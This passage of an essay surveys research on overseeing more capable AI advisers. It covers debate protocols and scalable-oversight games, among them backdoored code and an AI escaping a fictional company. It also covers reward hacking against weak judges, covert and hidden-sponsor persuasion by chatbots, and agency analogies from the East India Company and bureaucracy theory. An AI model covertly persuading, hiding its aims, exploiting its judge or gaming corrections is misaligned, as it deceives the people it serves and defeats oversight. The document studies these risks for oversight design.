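This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all 1,000 steps of Alice's argument are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance and still maintain that one of them is probably false. Alice can challenge any step, but she can only show that his estimate for it is off by a tenth of a percentage point. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her claim is stable enough, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion, and she can settle every smaller claim herself.

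Real engineering arguments might meet the condition. For example, a designer could give several independent reasons why a bridge will stand, so that a small doubt about any one of them matters little. An institution can ask for arguments like this even if it never runs a formal debate. But some true conclusions rest on one long chain of steps, and the method doesn't help with those.

### What happens as the gap grows

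The theorems assume perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the last small question wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models do in practice. Models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer faced an opponent trying to defeat oversight. The paper measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, calculated from people's comparisons of chatbots. A player rated 400 points below its opponent at the game they are playing should win about one time in eleven.

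Researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. The overseer could work through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
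| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher score is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, while a player who moved at random in the other games would almost never win. So none of the four methods works well at this gap, and the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

The effects of greater ability are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge, presumably because the extra ability helped both sides of the debate equally. With backdoor code, however, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

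A chain of overseers works only if every link holds. If five links each hold 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five hold together 59% of the time. Adding links helps only if the smaller capability gap at each link makes it reliable enough to offset the added chances of failure. Engels and colleagues found that in games that favour the opponent, a single link is usually best.

I would not read these percentages as the odds of controlling any real system.

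The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, they misbehaved because they were prompted to, and the estimates come from straight lines fitted to the results of fairly simple games. The comparison between the games is probably more reliable than any single estimate.

### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people and analysed 507 decisions. The questions concerned ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

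Of 92 people, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but perhaps half of it could come from shaken confidence, because people who start at 41% and become unsure enough to guess would rise to 50%. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is also consistent with guessing. The result supports the view that two opposed advisers are safer than one, but it doesn't show whether judges can find the truth often enough to be relied on.

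When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% after. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the judgments. A committee could apply these results by collecting written votes before it meets and treating unsure cases as undecided.

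Judges also bring assumptions about the adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what most office workers believe about the AI they use. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from GPT-3.5. The AI's own answers were right exactly 75% of the time. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

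Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong. Oversight is meant to catch those mistakes, and overall accuracy can hide a failure to do so, since a judge who always agrees with a 75% accurate adviser also scores 75% without catching any.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received the AI's suggestions for checking its answer. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. In both groups, people grew more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which could make things worse, because a judge who almost never sees an error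 has less reason to look for one.

### AI judges and AI training

Paying people to judge every answer a modern AI produces would be too expensive, so developers often use a weaker AI as the judge. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% (not statistically significant) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed a case, while panels of copies of one model tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right.

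In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

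Adding a critic helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the two failures. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and rebuttals added almost nothing to a single critique. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an institution could run the same test before relying on a critic, by giving the critic and judge old cases with known answers.

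A judge also has to stay reliable when the model it judges is trained on its verdicts. Wen and others had already shown that training on human approval can reward convincing but wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) examined whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the true answers only for measurement.

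Without a critic, the model's reward from the judge kept rising while its accuracy in mathematics fell. When the same model also played a critic, with a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Reward for the solver | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one. The stability is more useful than the two percentage points, because in a field without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

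In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. The narrow channel protected a weak receiver here, although Kenton and colleagues note that it also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. They expect that without such limits, debate training would by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

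With a much weaker judge, a second reply from the solver partly compensated for the weakness. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, but they tested finished models rather than training new ones. Kenton and colleagues also found that even a critic that could recognise the right verdict was slow to learn how to convince the judge of it. Every problem in their experiment had a definite numerical answer, so it provides little evidence about a model that writes policy advice.

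### Which decisions an institution can check

An institution can rely on an untrusted prover to the extent that it can turn a decision into claims it can test. Many decisions have parts that can be tested this way, though few can be tested in full.

| Decision | What the institution can check | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a timetable | That no room or speaker is double-booked | Whether the list of requirements is complete |
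| Adopt rules for access to files | With a proof, that the rules never admit an outsider | Who should count as an outsider |
| Choose the cheapest delivery routes | With a proof, that no cheaper set exists | Whether the cost figures are true |
| Set a budget from a revenue forecast | The arithmetic now, and the forecast's accuracy next year | Whether to trust the forecast today |
| Reform pensions | That a formula stays within a stated budget | What the reform is for |

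The delivery routes are the most surprising entry, because an institution can in principle check that a plan is the cheapest without taking the expert's word for it. Anyone can add up the cost of one plan, but the claim that no cheaper plan exists covers more plans than anyone could examine, just as the claim that no relabelling works covers too many relabellings. To check it, the institution may need software and a prover willing to do the extra work.

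The right-hand column contains facts about the world and choices about aims. No protocol can establish from a conversation that a fuel price is correct, so someone has to check it, preferably through a source the prover doesn't control. Debate can help people weigh the evidence, with roughly the reliability that Carro and colleagues measured.

Aims are harder still, because there is no right answer to score the judge against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 questions without right answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Models were more persuasive when they argued for a position they already held, which mildly supports the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's supposed opinions. The second speaker also had an advantage. A board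 that held such a debate about pensions would learn which argument had persuaded it, and it should at least have both sides submit their arguments at the same time so that neither benefits from going second.

Even where every claim has a test, the prover may choose which claims to prove. A contractor could supply flawless proofs that a control system never overheats and never loses data, but no proof that it can be switched off. The institution can prevent this by listing the properties it needs before the contractor starts work, and by treating a missing proof as a failed one. It will then sometimes reject a safe system, as it would with AIs that nobody can verify.

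## Experiments that slowed down or concealed a persuasive AI

Most advice reaches an institution without a proof, so its effect depends on whether it persuades someone. In 2026, two teams measured how much particular limits reduce an AI's power to persuade. One team made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The other gave people an everyday chatbot that secretly argued one side of a policy question to some of them for eight weeks.

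### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered their main analyses. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

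The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because most were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
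|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a contest of 1,154 lay people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual debater or lay person had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

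In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with people who had discussed something else, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

An AI doesn't always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice. The results may differ because these participants were discussing a decision with an adviser, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI to raise money. An institution therefore cannot measure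 an adviser's influence by asking its staff how convincing they found it.

### Fifty-five words every 92 seconds

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, making it at least 500 times as fast, far below the 60-billion-fold advantage in "That Alien Message". The second experiment was designed to close this gap from both sides.

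The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their old conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The researchers also slowed the AI down, aiming for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The models kept to a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day. If a model had averaged M words over a share p of its planned conversations, its next target was

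(51 − p × M) / (1 − p)

A model that averaged 60 words per reply over the first half would get a target of 42 for the second. The AI's replies averaged 55 words.

| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | About 10 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | About 10 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | About 14 |

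Slowing the AI cut its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. But the slowed AI still moved opinion by about 10 points, only about 30% less than it did without the limit. An institution that slowed its AI adviser to this pace would still have an adviser as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

The limit both reduced the number of words and delayed the replies, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Conversations had almost as many replies as before, but the number of words per conversation fell from about 1,900 to about 350. Length is therefore the more likely cause, although Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also leave people less opportunity to think of objections. An institution could separate the two effects by comparing short, immediate replies with long, delayed ones.

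The proposed explanation is the amount of information the AI provided. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

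If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 per doubling. If the pattern held for smaller numbers, an AI limited to six claims would still move opinion by about 7 points, and one limited to three by between 4 and 5. This is a rough extrapolation from two conditions, but it suggests that modestly tightening an already low limit on claims would achieve little.

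The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters apparently made only about five per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. I inferred the five from their reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they did something else that wasn't counted.

### More claims, and more false ones

In an earlier set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Of the instructions given to the models, the most persuasive was to use facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction to appeal to people's moral values was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

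The researchers then used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and validated a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the most persuasive models gave more information. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

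The 2025 study also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average AI in the study | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

A listener would also hear about 15 accurate claims instead of five, so such conversations could both inform and mislead people. The falsehoods do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI may therefore mislead people as a by-product of making so many claims, even if nobody has told it to deceive them.

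Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

An institution can check facts outside the conversation, and a limit on length leaves it fewer claims to check, a benefit the experiments did not measure. If a clerk needs ten minutes per claim, checking one conversation with the unrestricted AI would take more than six hours, while checking one with the slowed AI would take two. But fact-checking would not reveal what an adviser had left out.

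Forbidding conversation also gives only partial protection. In the 2025 study, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The message therefore had about 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect, even though it could not respond to the reader.

### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for its subject to come up. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

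For 1,422 participants, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, participants in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

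Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a ballot proposal, the covert assistant changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21. The margin of error for the covert assistant's effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result is consistent with no effect on the vote.

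The covert assistant seldom had a chance to argue. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs, money and automation, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, only 60% of the group ever encountered the subject, and the assistant argued its assigned side with just 44%. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Some political subjects would have given the assistant far fewer chances, since only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion.

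But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives an estimate for the people whom the assistant actually argued with:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had more openings for arguments later received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. When the covert assistant mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, while the open chatbot wrote 212. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about someone's budget probably isn't very persuasive.

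Secrecy was also imperfect, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose assistant argued harder would risk losing customers, but an official whose department has bought the system can't stop using it so easily.

### When the subject is certain to come up

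Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tried a similar secret instruction on another subject, social media. The important difference was that they paid participants to discuss the subject with the assistant, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. This figure is only roughly comparable with 0.034, because the subject and the comparison group were different, but it suggests that a hidden persuader does considerably better when it doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade.

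Shopping always provides such an opening. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose one to receive. If people chose at random, 20% would pick a sponsored book.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
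| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Concealment halved the chatbot's effect, from about 41 points above chance to 21, and made the persuasion much harder to notice. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Participants were choosing a free book, and many may not have cared much which one they got. An official choosing between suppliers would have more reason to take care, but the system would again be set up to influence a decision identified in advance.

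Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. Searching for manipulative language may work less well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Across studies with 10,101 people in three countries, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

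A persuader can also conceal that it is an AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 471 small groups that worked together by text, many of which included undisclosed AI teammates. Participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the humans as AI, which was no better than chance at telling them apart. Software could tell them apart very accurately from the same conversations. A committee that meets by text should therefore verify who its members are and not rely on people to notice an AI.

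### Doctors and judges

Professionals can resist an AI's advice and still be influenced by it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors chose the AI's recommended treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 26.8% of the time when they saw it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

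The doctors did not always follow the recommendation, though. If they had, they would have chosen one of the best treatments in 31.8% of cases. They chose one in 56.3% of cases with advice and 47.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar treatment with a slightly different dose of fluids or drugs, which was often better.

This is encouraging as long as the AI doesn't anticipate the correction. If a capable adviser knew that doctors tended to move one step away from its recommendation in a particular direction, it could shift its recommendation one step the other way to get the result it wanted, much as the engineer adds back whatever the council subtracts.

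Very short advice can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. It gave them only a suggested category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%.

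A 55-word limit would have made no difference, because each message was just one category from a short scale. Ten correct answers were enough to create unwarranted trust in the later ones, as in Sobel's account of reputation. The pattern of errors was artificial, and a hospital would probably notice a system that was wrong 30% of the time, but it might not notice one that was wrong only in the few cases that mattered to the sender.

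Officials who often agree with an AI may not be influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites one study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. Some of those judges would have made the same decision anyway. An institution can find out how often advice changes decisions by having officials record a provisional decision before they see the advice.

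An AI may influence an institution even if it is kept away from the officials. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Nobody had told the chatbot to persuade anyone, but it usually warned about the risks of medicines and recommended tests without reservations, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to limit their legal liability.

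Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, but access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. The effect was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. A rule against doctors consulting chatbots would not have prevented it, because the patients brought the advice to them. It is unclear whether the effect made treatment better or worse.

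By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare consultations. Doctors' notes with and without its help showed no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Notes are a less direct measure than prescriptions, but the trial shows that an AI can take part in a consultation without visibly steering it.

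### From paid volunteers to officials

The two main experiments lead to opposite expectations about an institution. If an official's use of AI resembles ordinary chatting, the AI's influence should be small because the relevant subject rarely comes up. People in Velez and colleagues' covert group had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks, and basic income came up in only about two of them. If the official's use resembles a conversation about an assigned subject, the influence could be large. An official who has to consult a system every day about the decision at hand is much closer to this second case. A civil servant working on a benefits reform, for example, might discuss it in most conversations.

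A capable system may also be able to create its own opportunities to persuade. To give their covert assistant more openings, Velez and colleagues changed the news people saw and the topics the home page suggested. An AI that writes an agency's morning briefing or drafts its agendas could make similar changes itself.

Officials should be harder to persuade than paid volunteers because they often know the subject well, have colleagues who will question them and can take longer than 14 minutes. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. That is only modest protection, and the figures measure the AI's lead over people, not its total effect. Getting a ministry to sign a contract is also harder than moving a rating from 50 to 60.

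Small effects can still matter to an institution that makes many close decisions. Suppose nine committee members vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Raising each member's chance of voting yes by 1 percentage point raises the chance of a yes majority from 50% to about 52.5%. Raising it by 21 points makes the chance of a yes majority about 91%. If an agency made 400 such decisions a year, the smaller shift would change about ten of them on average, and no single vote would look unusual.

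Researchers also chose the goals of the AIs in both main experiments. The experiments therefore measure how well a model can persuade when told to, and provide no evidence that a model would pursue aims of its own. A model can influence people without such aims, as the Chinese hospital shows. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model flattered people and was sympathetic to their first inclinations, yet its advice brought the decisions of two groups with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If everyone in an institution consults the same model, their opinions may become less independent, which would weaken the protection of having many readers.

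It is harder to say how far the results extend to a much more capable agent. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift opinion by only another 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training shifted opinion by amounts 3.5 points apart. So far, scale alone has increased persuasiveness rather slowly.

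The slowed AI tied with the debaters because its advantage had come from volume. A superintelligence might have a different advantage, such as knowing which 55 words would work on a particular minister. The tie doesn't rule this out, because the researchers slowed existing models by instruction and did not train any of them to persuade in short messages. Limiting throughput is reasonable protection against an adviser that wins by saying more, but the committee would need other protections against one that chooses its words better than anyone else. These could include opposing advisers, as in debate before a judge, or a delay before the committee acts.

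Experiments offer some evidence about how long such a delay would have to be. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. So a committee that waited a month before voting would still feel much of the influence of a single conversation. If it kept consulting the same adviser while it waited, the delay might achieve very little.

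## Officials and distant agents who know more than those they serve

The English East India Company had to work with communication delays much longer than a month. This trading company, founded in 1600, came to rule much of India on the orders of 24 directors in London. Its employees in India, whom it called servants, were no cleverer than the directors, some of whom had served there themselves. Any control the servants gained came from distance and local knowledge, so the case shows how much control those advantages can give without superior intelligence.

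### Two years for an answer

The historian Daniel Headrick wrote in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that before steamships a letter from Europe took five to eight months to reach India. Monsoon winds could delay the reply until two years after the first letter left. *Asia Economy 1804*, a compilation of old news items, includes one dated 17 March 1804 about a letter the directors had written seven months earlier. With a two-year wait for each answer, a governor who served five years could complete only two exchanges with London.

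The channel was slow but carried many documents. The National Archives lists the draft despatches to Bengal alone under 124 reference numbers, the first of which is a whole volume. In the other direction, departments of the Bengal government sent the directors political and confidential information, some of it about disaffection in the Madras army, according to British Online Archives' *Correspondence with the directors of the East India Co., 1793-1813*. The directors therefore got much of their intelligence from officials they were supposed to supervise.

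Delay mattered most when a servant of the East India Company did something that was hard to undo. In August 1765 Robert Clive accepted the right to collect Bengal's taxes from the Mughal emperor. The news reached London the following April. By then the Company's directors could only approve the deal or try to give back the revenue of a whole province. In 1800 Richard Wellesley, the governor-general, founded a college in Calcutta without asking the directors. Their order to close it arrived two years later, but Wellesley put off obeying it, and the college survived in reduced form.

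The directors tried to get more than one account of events. They required each governor's council to send home copies of its proceedings, including any dissents. In 1773 Parliament gave the governor-general four councillors who could outvote him. Three of them opposed the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for two years and sent their accusations to London. The directors learned more, but the government in Calcutta was often bitterly divided, and in 1786 Parliament let the governor-general overrule his council.

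The East India Company's directors also made their servants' jobs worth keeping. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) found that the company's contracts worked because servants could trade on their own account and the directors could dismiss them. Salaries and the bonds that servants posted before starting did little to enforce the contracts.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a servant has ten years left in India, and private trade earns him £500 a year more than he could make elsewhere. He can commit a fraud worth £2,000. If the directors find out, his dismissal arrives two years later and costs him eight years of that extra income, or £4,000, so the fraud pays only if his chance of being caught is below one half. If he instead earned only a salary £20 a year above what he could make elsewhere, dismissal would cost him £160, and the fraud would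 pay even if he were certain to be caught. In his last two years, the threat of dismissal can't deter him in either case, because he will have sailed home before the letter arrives.

Under this method, the servants used company resources for their private trade, a small abuse that the directors tolerated to deter larger ones. The directors could punish a governor for starting a war but could not act in time to stop it.

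### The minister as amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a minister could depend on his officials as much as the directors depended on their agents, even without an ocean between them. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, Weber described the political master of a trained bureaucracy as a dilettante facing experts. He thought this was true even of an absolute monarch. In his account, Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

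Officials start with more knowledge than those they serve, and Weber argued that they add to this advantage through secrecy. He accepted that some secrets are necessary, for example in diplomacy, but thought that officials keep far more than they need. He expected them to resist any parliament that tried to consult its own experts or question interest groups. He thought only businesses were better informed than officials, and only in their own fields, because a business that gets its facts wrong loses money.

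### An offer the legislature cannot refuse

The economist William Niskanen modeled this kind of dependence in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a government bureau wants the largest budget it can get. It knows what its work costs and how much the legislature values that work. The legislature doesn't know the costs and has no other supplier. The bureau offers a fixed amount of work for a fixed budget, and the legislature can only accept or refuse.

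Suppose the work is road repair and each mile costs 60. The first mile is worth almost 100 to the legislature, and each further mile is worth 1 less, so mile number q is worth 100 − q. The legislature would do best to stop at 40 miles, where another mile is worth exactly what it costs. But the bureau can ask for the largest programme whose total value still covers its cost:

100q − q²/2 = 60q

This gives q = 80, twice the best amount. The legislature gains 800 on the first 40 miles and loses 800 on the next 40, so it is no better off than with no repairs, but it would gain nothing by refusing.

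More generally, if mile q is worth a − bq and each mile costs c, the best amount is (a − c)/b, and the bureau supplies twice that provided c is at least half of a. If each mile cost 30, the best amount would be 70 miles, but the bureau would repair 100 rather than 140, because the total value peaks at 100 miles. It would collect a budget of 5,000 and have 2,000 left over to spend as it liked.

The bureau's power comes mostly from making the only offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that Niskanen had made the legislature too passive. Suppose the legislature hides its own valuation, asks the bureau for a price per mile and then chooses how many miles to buy. At a price of 60 it buys 40 miles, for a budget of 2,400, and at 70 it buys only 30, for 2,100. The bureau can't cover its costs below 60, so it gets the largest budget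 by quoting its true cost, even though nobody has checked that cost.

If each mile really cost 30, the bureau would quote 50 per mile, and the legislature would buy 50 miles instead of 70. The legislature would still gain 1,250, compared with nothing under the original offer.

### When it pays to know less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who is informed 90% of the time decides 81% of cases if his superior is informed 10% of the time.

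The obvious remedy is for her to learn more, but Aghion and Tirole show that this can backfire. Finding good projects takes effort, and he makes less of it if he expects her to overrule him. Suppose his costs are such that he is always informed exactly as often as she isn't. Her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and his favourite is worth 80 to her if their interests are close or 50 if they are further apart. Before the cost of her own inquiries, she can expect:

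| She is informed | He is informed | He decides | No project | Her payoff, close interests | Her payoff, interests further apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 9% | 74.8 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70.0 | 62.5 |

A manager who can largely trust her subordinates loses by becoming better informed, because she then interferes more. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm should give its managers slightly more to supervise than they can handle. The overload keeps a manager from learning enough to want to interfere, whereas if she merely promised not to, she would break the promise whenever she learned enough.

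This argument for ignorance depends on the subordinate needing encouragement to do research. If an AI did the same research whether or not anyone overruled it, its overseers would no longer have this reason to stay ignorant and should learn as much as their time and resources allow.

Deadlines discourage a superior from investigating, so a subordinate whose project mainly benefits himself might submit it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who understood this could treat lateness as a warning and examine late proposals more closely.

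### Complaints, procedures and rival experts

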